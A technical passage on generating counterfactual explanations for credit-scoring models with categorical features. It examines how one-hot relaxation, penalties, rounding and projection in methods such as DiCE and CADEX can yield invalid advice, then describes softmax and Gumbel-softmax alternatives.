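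Better tuning would not remove these fractions. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) explains why for linear models. The valid categories are the corners of a region, which is a triangle for housing, and a linear objective over that region has its minimum at a corner. Requiring that the model's output be an approval cuts across the region and creates new corners along the cut. The point (0.6, 0.4, 0) is one of these new corners, so even a perfect solver for the relaxed problem could return it.

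Relaxation can also make the search change the wrong feature. Suppose the tenant's income can vary again, and each MAD (£10,000) adds 0.8 to the logit. Raising her income by 1.25 MADs, or £12,500, closes the gap. Moving 0.4 from rent to own also closes it, and changes two entries by 0.4 each, for an L1 distance of 0.8, so the relaxed search changes housing instead. But a complete switch from renting to owning has a distance of 2, so the raise is the closer answer. Even if the relaxed result were rounded to owning, the bank would be telling her to buy a house when earning £12,500 more would be enough.

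In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) found that after relaxing and rounding, some results were far from the best available and others no longer received the target class. They also ran an older search method, which handles only continuous features, on one-hot columns and rounded at the end. It produced a valid result in 28% of cases on census income data and 22% on credit data. On the other four datasets, which include handwritten digits and spam, it succeeded every time.

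That contrast suggests that the rounding causes the failures. But the models were decision trees and the tests used only 20 cases per class, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a neural network would fail.

### Approval between the categories

In the tenant's case there was at least a legal housing category that worked. Now suppose the model is

logit = −1 + 4 × min(rent, own)

For someone who rents, owns or lives for free, one of the two entries is 0, so the logit is −1 and the bank refuses. At (0.5, 0.5, 0) the logit is 1. A search that starts from renting follows a slope of 4 in the "own" direction and ends at an approval that matches no real applicant. No rounding rule can turn this result into a valid approval, because the bank refuses all three categories.

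An ordinary network can contain this formula, even though it looks contrived. For example, one hidden unit could compute max(0, own) and another max(0, own − rent). The first minus the second is min(rent, own). On every legal row, both units equal 1 for owners and 0 for everyone else, so their difference is zero throughout the training data. Changing the factor of 4 to 40 or −7 would therefore not change any training prediction.

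The training data has no points between categories, so the network's output there depends on its random starting weights and on the data it did fit. High accuracy on real applicants is no evidence that its output is sensible at (0.5, 0.5, 0).

A numerical column can also contain categories. Russell describes a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO in which "months since most recent delinquency" holds either a number of months or a special code. The code −7 means that the condition was not met, for example because there were no delinquencies, and −9 means that there is no credit bureau record. Gradient descent treats these codes as ordinary numbers, so it places an applicant who has never missed a payment seven months beyond one who missed a payment today, in the direction of *more* recent trouble. Russell gives each code its own indicator column, but warns that the extra columns allow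 nonsensical states, such as every indicator being on at once.

### The sum-to-one penalty

The usual defence against such states is a *sum-to-one penalty*. For each one-hot block, DiCE adds the squared deviation of the block's sum from 1:

penalty = Σ over blocks (sum of the block's entries − 1)²

If all three housing entries are 1, the penalty is 4. At (1, 0.8, 0) it is 0.64, and at any legal category it is 0.

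The penalty is also 0 at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0), the two points where the examples above went wrong. Raising its weight makes no difference there, because any multiple of 0 is 0. The penalty pushes the entries to sum to 1, but it doesn't make the search choose a category. In DiCE, only the final rounding selects one.

The term's effect still depends on its weight. Mothilal and colleagues report using a "high penalty", while Sanderson and colleagues add the same squared term to GradCFA's loss without a separate weight, so its weight is effectively 1. The default weight is 0.1 in the code that accompanies DiCE, InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_tensorflow1*.

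A small model shows how this default can fail. Give it four input columns, income and the three housing entries, with income frozen and logit = −1 + 2.5 × own. Under the library's other defaults, the loss for one counterfactual is the hinge loss plus 0.5 times the L1 distance averaged over the four columns, plus the weighted penalty. The minimum of that loss is:

| Penalty weight | rent | own | free | Rounds to |
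|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0 | rent, refused |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0 | own, approved |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0 | own, approved |

In all three rows the hinge loss raises "own" to 0.80. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is too weak to overcome the distance term, which keeps "rent" near its original value of 1, so the applicant has high values for both renting and owning. The library rounds a candidate and checks its class before treating the search as converged, so it would not accept this one. But the search would spend its remaining steps at a point that is still classified as a refusal after rounding.

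The default weight is riskiest for models with few columns, because the library divides the distance by the number of columns but does not divide the penalty. With fifty columns, "rent" would settle at 0.25 even at the default weight. Users can easily check for the problem by printing the sum of each block before rounding, and can raise the weight if the sums are far from 1.

Very large weights cause a different problem by turning the loss into a narrow valley, where a small step off the line of correct sums produces a huge gradient back towards it. With three levels and a weight of 10, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.03. Russell describes a similar problem with large weights on the prediction loss, which create a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary.

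### Penalties that favour legal points

To discourage mixtures, a penalty has to be zero at the legal categories and positive between them. The simplest one is

Σ x(1 − x)

summed over the entries of the block. It equals 0 when every entry is 0 or 1, 0.48 at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5, 0). It is also 0 at (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so the loss still needs the sum-to-one term. The program has to clip the entries as well, because x(1 − x) is negative outside the range from 0 to 1 and descent would send them off towards infinity.

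Venturini, Patracone and colleagues study this penalty in *Relax and penalize* (2023), where they use it to tune the yes/no settings of machine-learning systems. They prove that above a certain penalty weight, the penalised problem has the same best solutions as the original problem, which allows only legal values. The theorem requires bounded inputs and a limit on how steep the rest of the loss can be. A typical network with clipped inputs meets both conditions.

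The theorem is about the global minimum, but descent finds only local minima. Under a heavy penalty, every legal category is a local minimum, including the applicant's original one, so a large enough weight does not solve the whole problem.

The tenant's case gives a numerical example of the barrier. Let t be the share of her block that has moved from rent to own, so that the block is (1 − t, t, 0) and the penalty is 2t(1 − t). The penalty is zero at both ends and peaks halfway between them. The total loss is the hinge loss, plus 0.5 times the L1 distance (here a plain sum over the columns), plus μ times the penalty, with logit = −1 + 2.5t.

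At t = 0, the hinge loss contributes a slope of −2.5, the distance +1 and the penalty +2μ. The search leaves renting only if the total is negative, which requires μ below 0.75. Without a penalty, the search would stop at t = 0.8, where the hinge loss reaches zero. It continues to t = 1 only if the penalty's slope at t = 0.8, −1.2μ, outweighs the distance term's +1, which requires μ above 0.83.

No fixed weight satisfies both conditions. A weight that starts near zero and rises past 0.83 once the search has reached 0.8 satisfies them, and the tenant's block ends at exactly (0, 1, 0). For this reason, the weight on such penalties usually follows a schedule. Venturini and colleagues solve a sequence of problems with increasing weights, starting each from the previous solution.

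Entropy, −Σ x log x, is another common penalty with a similar hill, but its slope is infinite at 0 and 1. The factual input is always legal, so its shares are all 0 or 1, and any positive weight traps a search that starts there. If the search starts with a share of 0.01 already moved to "own", the slope falls to about 4.6, and the search can move the tenant out of "rent" for weights below about 0.33. It is safer to add the entropy penalty only after the categories have had time to move.

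### What a schedule cannot fix

Raising the weight gradually doesn't help if the search settles on the wrong side of the penalty's peak. Suppose again that owning adds 5 to the logit, but the hinge loss now reaches zero at t = 0.4, closer to renting than to owning. The search stays there until μ passes 10, then moves back to renting, and the bank refuses. Owning has a total loss of 1 and renting has a total loss of 2, so the correct answer does have the lower loss, but descent doesn't reach it.

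A schedule of this kind is close to slowly rounding to the nearest category. Its advantage over rounding at the end is that the other features can adjust while the category settles. Student 4's LSAT target, for example, could have come down from 39.3 towards 35.8 as race moved to 0. Venturini and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that once the discrete features reach allowed values, the continuous features are at a local minimum for those values. The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of category, which may still be poor.

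For the min(rent, own) model, the penalty may not produce a category at all. The hinge loss has a sharp V at t = 0.5, while the penalty is flat at its peak there, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) remains a local minimum at any penalty weight. In practice, a large weight makes the V so narrow that an ordinary step jumps out of it, but every category the search could then land on is a refusal.

Venturini and colleagues' result on local minima does not cover such points. They show that, with a large enough weight, a local minimum must be legal if some legal point differs from it by less than 0.5 in every entry. For a three-level feature, this condition leaves out the triangle between the midpoints (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter of all possible mixtures. The share rises to half for four levels and 98% for ten, which an "occupation" feature could easily have.

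In Venturini and colleagues' experiments, the search stayed well inside the covered region once the weight was high enough. But the two tasks they tested were very different from credit scoring, and a search over categorical features with many levels, started from random points, could much more easily end up outside that region.

*Controlling Continuous Relaxation for Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) starts with a negative penalty weight, which rewards in-between values and smooths the loss. The weight then rises until it is positive and the variables settle on legal values. In a counterfactual search, a negative starting weight would make the penalty push a feature away from its original category instead of keeping it there.

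However, starting with a negative μ would push every category in the row, including those that have no effect on the decision. In the loss above, the distance term holds an irrelevant category in place only while μ is above −0.5. It is therefore safer to start μ only slightly below zero and check afterwards that unrelated categories have returned to their original values.

### The price of switching a category

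Whether the search changes a category at all depends partly on how heavily the distance term penalizes the change. In InterpretML's code, every one-hot column has a weight of 1 by default. Changing from renting to owning changes two columns by 1 each, so it adds 2 to the distance, as much as moving income by two MADs. In the DiCE paper, Mothilal and colleagues define the distance for a category as 1 if it has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Descent can use the column-by-column distance but not this one.

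This difference determines which advice the tenant gets. Her legal options are to earn £12,500 more, which is a distance of 1.25, or to own her home. Earning more is closer if switching categories adds 2 to the distance, but owning is closer if it adds 1, even though the model is the same. The storage format also matters, because switching a yes/no feature adds 1 if it is stored in one column and 2 if it is stored in two.

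Averaging also changes the weight of a categorical switch relative to a numerical change. The paper averages numerical distances over the numerical features and categorical distances over the categorical ones. The German credit data has 5 numerical features and 15 categorical ones, so a change of one MAD adds 1/5 to the numerical average and a switch adds 1/15 to the categorical average. If a program simply adds the two averages, a switch counts as much as a third of a MAD, which is one-sixth of its relative weight in the library's loss.

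The 2017 formula divides each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD). This fails for a switch between categories because, as Russell points out, a column of zeros and ones always has a MAD of zero. He replaces the MAD with the column's standard deviation times a constant that makes it comparable to a MAD. His formula for the constant gives 0.67, but the number printed next to it is 1.48, which is one divided by 0.67. The correct multiplier is 0.67, and using 1.48 would reduce the penalty for every switch by more than half.

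With the right constant, the penalty is about 3 for switching to a level that half the customers have and about 5 for switching to one that a tenth of them have, so rarer levels get a larger penalty. Mothilal and colleagues doubt that frequency is a good measure of difficulty, because a new educational degree is hard to get no matter how many people already have one.

The opposite worry is that categories hardly ever change. *TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient-based methods on five financial datasets and found that the existing ones were biased towards particular types of feature, for example changing mostly numbers. It attributes this bias to the way these methods handle categories, through penalties such as sum-to-one or through processing after the search. This fits the tenant's case, where rounding removes a 0.4 shift in housing but would keep any change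 in income. The explanation is simpler for the 2017 method, which *TABCF* describes as holding categorical features at their original values, so it could change only numbers in that comparison.

The distance added by a category switch is not the whole cause, however. In Panagiotou and colleagues' method, numerical features run from 0 to 1, so a change in income adds at most 1 to the distance, while any category switch adds 2. They report no bias despite this difference. Their search moves through a learned continuous space and passes legal one-hot categories to the model at every step, so a half-finished switch can never produce an approval.

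A single penalty per switch also treats all switches of a feature as equal. Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, object that a 0-or-1 distance cannot express how similar two levels are. Going from a bachelor's degree to a master's gets the same penalty as going from no qualifications to a doctorate. They measure the distance between levels in a space that a neural network learns from the data, which avoids setting a weight for each category by hand. But levels that look similar in the data are not necessarily easy to move between. If the counterfactual is meant as advice, a short table of penalties set by someone who knows the applicants is probably more useful.

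The DiCE library looks up feature weights by encoded column, so a weight listed under "housing" instead of under the individual housing columns has no effect, and each of those columns keeps its default weight of 1.

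## Rounding during and after the search

Whatever penalties the loss contains, the descent usually leaves some discrete features at in-between values, which the program has to round before the row can describe an applicant. It can round once, after the search. It can round a copy of the row during the search and stop only when the model assigns the copy the desired class. Or it can round the working row itself every so often and continue the descent from there.

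Rounding once at the end is the simplest choice but also the riskiest, because it can turn an approval back into a refusal after the search is over, as the tenant's case showed. The printed algorithm for GradCFA, by Sanderson and colleagues, has no rounding step. It restarts only if the total loss is too high, and a relaxed row can have a low loss even when the nearest legal row is refused. Implementations should add a rounding step and check the rounded row.

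Testing a rounded copy of the row keeps the search from stopping at fractional values that reach the target class but lose it when rounded. The row itself keeps its fractions, so the descent can continue if the rounded copy fails the test. The DiCE library does this by default.

### The DiCE loop

In InterpretML's code for DiCE, each pass through the loop has these steps:

1. Adam moves the relaxed counterfactuals by one step.
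2. The program clips every column to its allowed range, which is 0 to 1 for one-hot columns.
3. It rounds a copy. In each one-hot block, the largest entry becomes 1 and the others become 0. Numbers keep only as many decimals as the program recorded for that feature in the training data.
4. It runs the model on the copy and, if the result is good enough, stores the copy as a fallback.
5. It compares the loss with the loss one step earlier. If the two differ by more than 0.00001, the descent continues.
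6. If the loss has settled, the program rounds and scores a copy again. It stops if every counterfactual passes, and otherwise returns to step 1.

The loop runs for 500 to 5,000 steps. The program then rounds the working rows themselves, and if any of them fails, it returns the fallback instead.

The fallback has two limitations. When a user asks for several counterfactuals, the program stores a set only if all of them pass at the same step. If one of five fails at every step, even a different one each time, the program stores nothing. The program also keeps the set whose scores are closest to the threshold, not the one closest to the applicant. A row that scores 0.51 and changes five features can therefore replace a row that scores 0.60 and changes one.

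Step 3 depends on the program recording the right number of decimals. According to an open issue listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / interpretml/DiCE issues and pull requests*, the program fails to detect this number correctly for very small or very large values, so a few returned numbers are worth comparing with the original data.

### The stopping threshold and ties

A rounded copy must reach the stopping threshold, a score of 0.5 by default. The test in step 6 rounds scores to three decimals, so a score of 0.4996 counts as 0.5 and passes. The check after the loop uses the exact score and rejects it, so the search can stop early with a result that the program then discards.

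A user who wants clearer approvals might raise the threshold to 0.7. If the next case needs the opposite class, its score has to end up below the threshold, and the library replaces 0.7 with 0.25. Similarly, it replaces a threshold under 0.5 with 0.75 when the desired class is "approve". Both replacements are slightly beyond the scores at which the default hinge loss stops changing the row, which are 0.73 for approval and 0.27 for the opposite class. If only numerical features can change, the search settles just short of the threshold and runs for all 5,000 steps. It can then report that it found nothing, even though the model would approve the row. Setting the threshold above 0.73 by hand causes the same problem.

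If two levels tie for the largest entry, the library picks the one whose column comes first, unless the user asks for a random choice. If the columns are ordered rent, own, free, a tenant's tie at (0.5, 0.5, 0) is rounded back to rent. The Julia library described in JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Categorical Features* always breaks ties at random, so two runs can give the same applicant different advice. Running the model on each tied level and keeping one that leads to approval avoids both problems and takes only a few extra predictions.

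### Why frequent projection freezes categories

*Projection* means moving a relaxed row to a legal one. By default, DiCE projects only copies of the working row until the search is over. The project_iter setting can make it also project the working row itself at a fixed interval, given in steps. The default value of 0 turns this off.

Projecting the working row means that once a category has switched, the other features can adjust to the legal value instead of to a fraction of it. But if the program projects too often, no category ever switches.

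Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, work out when a change to a one-hot block survives rounding. Their method looks for one direction of change that works for a whole group of people, but the arithmetic applies to a single applicant too. Suppose each step adds δ_new to the entry of the new level and δ_old to the entry of the current one. After k steps, the new level has the larger entry only if

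k × (δ_new − δ_old) > 1

The new level starts at 0 and the old one at 1, so the new level must gain more than 1 relative to the old one to exceed it.

While a gradient keeps its direction, Adam moves each column by about the learning rate per step, which is 0.05 in DiCE. If "own" rises from 0 by 0.05 per step and "rent" falls from 1 by 0.05, the difference shrinks by 0.1 per step, so the two entries tie after 10 steps and "own" leads after 11. If "rent" stays at 1, "own" can at most tie with it, because the program clips "own" at 1.

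| Projection interval | Housing before projection | Housing after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 10 steps | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | depends on the tie rule |
| 11 steps | (0.45, 0.55, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

With an interval of 5, a 5,000-step search would project 1,000 times, and the tenant would be renting after every projection.

Integer features have the same problem to a lesser degree. DiCE scales each numeric feature to between 0 and 1, so if the number of loans runs from 0 to 3, a step of 0.05 is 0.15 of a loan. It takes four steps to get more than halfway to the next whole number, so projecting every three steps would keep returning the feature to its starting value. An income with a range of £200,000 moves by £10,000 in one step and is hardly affected. Frequent projection therefore favours counterfactuals that change income over ones that change housing.

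An interval longer than 1 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 steps here and 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, gives an entry enough time to move all the way from 0 to 1. Fifty or a hundred steps would be a reasonable setting for DiCE. Even a long interval fails if the loss stops increasing the entry before it reaches 0.5. This happens when owning adds 5 to the tenant's logit and the entry for "own" stops at 0.4.

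### CADEX's early flip

CADEX, the method of Moore and colleagues, can switch a feature to a new category before that category's entry is the largest in its one-hot block. After each Adam step, it checks the second-highest entry in every block. If that entry is above a threshold, 0.2 in the paper, CADEX sets it to 1 and the others in the block to 0. This changes the working row, so the descent continues from the new category.

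The program handles integer features differently. It keeps their fractional values in the working row and rounds them only in the copy that it tests. The search ends as soon as the model assigns that copy to the desired class. CADEX has no distance term in its loss, so it relies on stopping early to keep the result close to the applicant's original values.

The early flip suits the gradient mask that CADEX uses to limit the number of changes, because the mask works on single columns. It may let "own" rise while holding "rent" at 1, and "own" would then have to exceed 1 to become the largest entry.

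To trace one category and one integer, suppose that a tenant has two loans and the bank's model is

logit = −0.5 + 1.5 × own − 0.8 × loans

She starts at −2.1. Owning her home would alone bring her to −0.6, and having one loan instead of two would alone bring her to −1.3, so she needs both changes. In this example, the mask lets only the "own" column and the number of loans change, and each step moves both by exactly 0.05.

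| Step | Working housing block | Working loans | Legal copy | Logit of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | rents, 2 loans | −2.1 |
| 4 | (1, 0.20, 0) | 1.80 | rents, 2 loans | −2.1 |
| 5 | (1, 0.25, 0), flipped to (0, 1, 0) | 1.75 | owns, 2 loans | −0.6 |
| 9 | (0, 1.20, 0) | 1.55 | owns, 2 loans | −0.6 |
| 11 | (0, 1.30, 0) | 1.45 | owns, 1 loan | 0.2 |

At step 4 the entry for "own" equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it, so the flip happens at step 5. The loans cross the halfway point at step 11, and the search stops with a legal approval. Without the flip, "own" would not have passed "rent" until step 21.

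The flip also works in the case where projection failed. When owning adds 5 to the logit, the block flips at step 5, long before "own" could stall at 0.4.

However, the threshold affects which advice the applicant gets. Switching housing takes 5 steps here and dropping a loan takes 11. If either change were enough by itself, CADEX's advice would be to buy a home. A threshold of 0.6 would reverse the order, because switching to "own" would then take 13 steps.

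Choosing the second-highest entry can also go wrong. Moore and colleagues reason that the highest entry is the original category and the second-highest is the one that the gradient has affected most. With Adam, the second assumption often fails. Adam scales each column's step by the size of its past gradients, so if the logit is linear, the entry for a level that adds 0.1 to it rises as fast as the entry for one that adds 5. If "own" and "free" are both rising, they reach 0.25 together, and the choice between them may depend on the order of the columns.

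The first part of the reasoning holds only until the first flip. Suppose the block has flipped to "own" but the bank still refuses. Five steps later, "free" is the second-highest entry and above 0.2, so the block flips again. The housing category can keep alternating until a change in some other feature leads to approval, so the final category depends on when that happens.

A better rule would be to run the model on each legal level before flipping and choose the level with the lowest loss. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Generation for Sparse and Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also proposes a loss-based update rule for one-hot categories. In its experiments on six public datasets, the method changed fewer values than existing methods did.

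The CADEX pseudocode also mistakenly computes the gradient at the original input in every round. The text describes ordinary gradient descent, so the code should compute the gradient at the current working row.

### CADEX on the German credit data

Moore and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 15 units on the German credit data. For each person in the training set, they ran CADEX ten times, each time skipping one more of the top-ranked columns. They repeated this with limits of 5, 7 and 10 on the number of columns that could change. For most people, at least three or four of the ten runs succeeded. That is enough to offer someone a choice, but a single run can easily fail.

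They also compared CADEX with the simplest alternative, finding the most similar real person in the training set who got the other decision. The CADEX results were much closer to the refused applicants. Part of that advantage may come from fractional values, which no real person in the table has.

The paper gives three explanations for one refused applicant. All their categories are valid, but several numbers are not whole, because Moore and colleagues applied the integer rule only to the number of existing credits and the number of dependants. The dataset records all the features below as whole numbers.

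| Feature | Original | Counterfactual | Nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (months) | 24 | 21.74 | 22 |
| Credit amount | 3,123 | 2,563.85 | 2,564 |
| Instalment percent | 4 | 3.77 | 4 |
| Age | 27 | 29.31 | 29 |
| Instalment percent (second explanation) | 4 | 3.59 | 4 |
| Age (second explanation) | 27 | 31.09 | 31 |

Rounding moves all six values back towards the original and erases both changes to the instalment. Moore and colleagues note that their search typically ends on the decision boundary, so even a small move back could turn these approvals into refusals. Adding the features to the integer rule would fix this, because the search would then continue until the whole-number version passed.

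One of the explanations changes the applicant from "female" to "male single". Moore and colleagues found such a change for every woman the model refused, and concluded that the model is biased. But the corrected version of this dataset shows that single men and non-single women share a code, so some of the people labelled "female" may be men. The result shows that the model uses this column, which is already a concern, but not that it favours men.

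Moore and colleagues also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the same data, and 86.1% of the CADEX counterfactuals changed the forest's decision too. This makes it less likely that most of the counterfactuals were quirks of one network.

### An outside test of legal encoding

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, tested ten counterfactual algorithms on 22 datasets, using default settings. They first counted every result that changed the class, then only those that were also legal, with proper one-hot blocks, numbers within the range of the data, and any known relations between features intact.

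| Type of data | Cases | CADEX changed the class | CADEX changed the class with a legal row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 1,327 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| Numbers only | 1,598 | 1,443 | 670 |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 797 | 597 |

Two of the entries for numbers and mixed data, 670 and 797, were calculated by subtraction from the published totals. CADEX lost no cases on purely categorical data, as its stopping test should ensure. Its losses came from data with numbers, where it has no built-in limit on how far a value can go. Clipping would probably recover many of these cases.

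On mixed data, CADEX produced the most legal results, but it changed many more values than the next best method, SEDC, which replaces feature values with their averages. SEDC produced only 114 legal results, but these left 97% of the values unchanged on average, compared with 57% for CADEX. The two percentages cover different cases, since each includes only that method's successes, but the difference is large.

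DiCE changed the class in 896 of the 1,000 mixed cases, but at most 114 of its results counted as legal. This low count is hard to explain, because the library's code rounds every category and clips every number before returning a result. Mazzine and Martens say they can't rule out problems with the implementations, so the count is weak evidence about DiCE's rounding.

### The 2020 DiCE results

Mothilal and colleagues got much better figures in their own tests, with close to 100% validity on all four datasets (census income, LendingClub loans, German credit and COMPAS). They report results for 500 random test cases, but the German test set has only 200 people, so the 500 can't all be different people.

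These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks had a single hidden layer, with 20 units for three of the datasets and 5 for LendingClub. Validity also does not measure whether rounding picked the best category, even when it is high.

COMPAS was the hardest dataset. Mothilal and colleagues think this is because it has only one continuous feature, the number of earlier offences. This is plausible, because with only one number to adjust, it is hard to compensate for a category that rounds the wrong way. It also fits the results on the German data, which caused less trouble despite having more categorical features, since it has more continuous ones too.

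Yet COMPAS has so few possible rows that the search doesn't need gradient descent. According to the paper's summary of the data, the four categorical features have between 2 and 6 levels, with an average of 3.25, so they must have 2, 2, 3 and 6 levels, which give 72 combinations. The number of offences runs from 0 to 38, so there are 72 × 39 = 2,808 possible rows. A program can run the network on all of them in well under a second and pick the closest valid one, without rounding.

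### Repairs when the rounded row fails

If the rounded row is a refusal, the relaxed solution is still useful as a starting point. Suppose the tenant's model is

logit = −1 + 2.5 × own + 0.8 × extra income

with extra income in units of £10,000. A relaxed search ends with her housing at (0.7, 0.3, 0) and £3,125 of extra income, for a logit of 0. Rounding returns her to renting, the logit falls to −0.75, and the bank refuses.

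The repair that takes the least computation is to **try the next-best levels**. The second-highest entry is "own", and one prediction shows that the bank would approve her as an owner. It would approve her even without the extra £3,125, so the program can restore her original income. With several categorical features, the program can change one block at a time and then try pairs. Searching for longer in the same direction is no substitute for trying other levels. Ley and colleagues prove that a fixed direction can only change a category to the level with the largest entry in that direction.

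Another repair is to **hold the categories fixed and run the descent again** on the numeric features. With housing held at "rent", the search finds that she needs £12,500 more. The program can then compare this answer with owning a home and return the closer one, or show her both. This repair works only if the search leaves the fixed features unchanged. A GitHub user reported that DiCE's gradient method ignored the list of features allowed to vary and changed all of them, so a program should compare the fixed columns before and after the search.

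**Demanding a margin** prevents many failures in advance, and works best for numbers. If the model is close to linear near the solution, rounding can lower the logit by at most

Σ |effect of one unit of the feature| × half the rounding unit

The earlier model's output changes by 0.1 per £1,000 of income and 0.2 per £1,000 of debt. Rounding both to the nearest £1,000 therefore changes the output by at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 is enough. When every change helps, each number can instead be rounded away from its original value. In the CADEX example, this would give a duration of 21 months and an age of 30.

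Categories need a much larger margin. If owning adds 5 to a starting logit of −1, "own" passes the halfway point only when the margin exceeds 1.5. An applicant who can't change her housing would have to meet the same margin through income. If each extra £10,000 adds 0.8 to the logit, she would need to earn £31,250 more, when £12,500 is enough without the margin. It is better to keep the margin small and repair the categories separately.

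If only a few features are hard to round, the program can **enumerate their legal values**. Three integer features with fractional solutions can be rounded up or down in only eight ways, and the model can score all eight in one batch. The same works for two or three categorical features with few levels, while the other features keep their rounded values. If no combination passes, the program can start from the most promising ones and run a short descent on the numeric features.

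None of these repairs can find an approved row if none exists. In the min(rent, own) model from the previous section, the bank refuses every housing category, so trying other categories won't help. If income is free to change and the model uses it, holding housing at one category and searching again may still work. If nothing else can change, there is no counterfactual, and the program should report that instead of returning the nearest relaxed row.

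## Replacing one-hot inputs with smooth variables that decode to categories

The repairs so far all start from gradient descent on the one-hot columns. Another approach runs descent on a continuous variable instead, which a function then converts to a category. The function can be a simple formula, a random draw, a lookup on a number line or a trained neural network.

### Softmax over free scores

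The simplest such function is the *softmax*. Each level of the feature gets a free score θ, which can be any number, and the model receives the shares

x_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

The shares are positive and add up to 1 for any scores, so the loss no longer needs a sum-to-one penalty and the program no longer has to clip the block.

A softmax can still produce mixtures. Scores of 0.41, 0 and −10 for rent, own and free give (0.6, 0.4, 0), the same point that rounding turned back into renting. A plain softmax therefore needs either a penalty that favours legal points or one of the methods below.

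The search can't start at exactly (1, 0, 0), because no finite scores produce it, and starting very close to it leaves almost no gradient. The slope of a share with respect to its own score is x_i(1 − x_i). For "own", this slope is 0.017 at scores of (4, 0, 0) but 0.00005 at (10, 0, 0), where plain gradient descent hardly moves. Adam largely compensates for the small slope. Scores of (2.9, 0, 0) start the tenant at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which leaves enough slope for either optimiser.

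### Adding noise: the Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, add random noise to the scores before applying the softmax:

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

Here π_i is the current probability of level i, which can come from a softmax over free scores. The noise g_i equals −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each level. The number τ is the *temperature*.

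With this kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, level i has the largest value of log π_i + g_i with probability exactly π_i. As the temperature approaches 0, the formula therefore becomes an ordinary random draw of a category. Above 0, it is a smooth approximation to that draw, so gradients can pass through it.

Suppose the current probabilities are 0.6 for renting, 0.3 for owning and 0.1 for living somewhere for free. Their logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the noise is 0.09, 1.03 and 0.37, the sums are −0.42, −0.17 and −1.93, so this draw selects "own". The tenant's model, with logit = −1 + 2.5 × own, then gives:

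| Temperature | rent | own | free | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| Exact draw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

At a temperature of 5, the model's input is a blend of all three categories and its output is a refusal, although it would approve an owner. At 0.1, the rounding gap almost disappears.

The drawback of a low temperature is that the gradient becomes erratic. Suppose the next draw swaps the noise for renting and owning, so that "rent" wins clearly. The slope of the "own" entry with respect to its score is then:

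| Temperature | Slope, first draw | Slope, second draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.0000008 |

At a high temperature, every draw gives nearly the same slope, but for a blend of categories that no applicant can have. This error is called *bias* because averaging more draws doesn't remove it. At a low temperature, the bias is small, but most draws give a slope near zero, and the few where categories nearly tie give a very large one. Zhang and colleagues show that the slope can reach 1/(4τ), which is 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. A search with few steps may get only near-zero slopes and leave the category unchanged.

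Jang and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. In one experiment they used τ = max(0.5, exp(−r × step)), with r equal to 0.0001 or 0.00001. Those rates suit long training runs, but a counterfactual search of 5,000 steps should use a larger r, because even r = 0.0001 would lower the temperature only to 0.61.

### Legal category forward, smooth gradient backward

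The *straight-through* variant gives the model a legal category at every step. In the forward pass, the program rounds the draw to a one-hot block and runs the model on it. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient as if it had used the smooth block. Because the model never scores a mixture of categories, the search can't stop at a mixture that would be approved when no single category would be.

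In Jang and colleagues' tests with categorical variables, the smooth version had a lower loss than the straight-through one, 59.0 against 59.7 on one task and 101.5 against 107.8 on another. But their networks could adapt to smooth inputs during training. The bank's network is frozen and was not trained on mixtures, so the straight-through version is the safer choice for a counterfactual search.

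The gradient is still a biased estimate, and *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reviews an explanation of why. To decide whether to switch from renting to owning, the search needs the difference in loss between the two. The basic straight-through estimator approximates this difference by extending the slope at the current category in a straight line to the other.

In the min(rent, own) model, where the bank refuses every category, this extension is badly wrong. The slope at "rent" points towards owning and the slope at "own" points back towards renting, so the search keeps switching between the two. The search never reports a false approval, but it also doesn't show that approval is impossible.

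A newer estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both categories. In this example the two slopes cancel, which is correct because both categories have the same loss. However, ReinMax's gradients are noisier. On an image-modelling network, Wang and Bui measured a gradient standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They propose two less noisy versions.

ReinMax isn't always more accurate than the straight-through estimator, because its averaging works best on smooth losses and the hinge loss has a corner. For the first tenant model, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true gradient of the average hinge loss with respect to the score for "own" is −0.42. The straight-through estimator gives −0.37 on average, and ReinMax gives −0.26.

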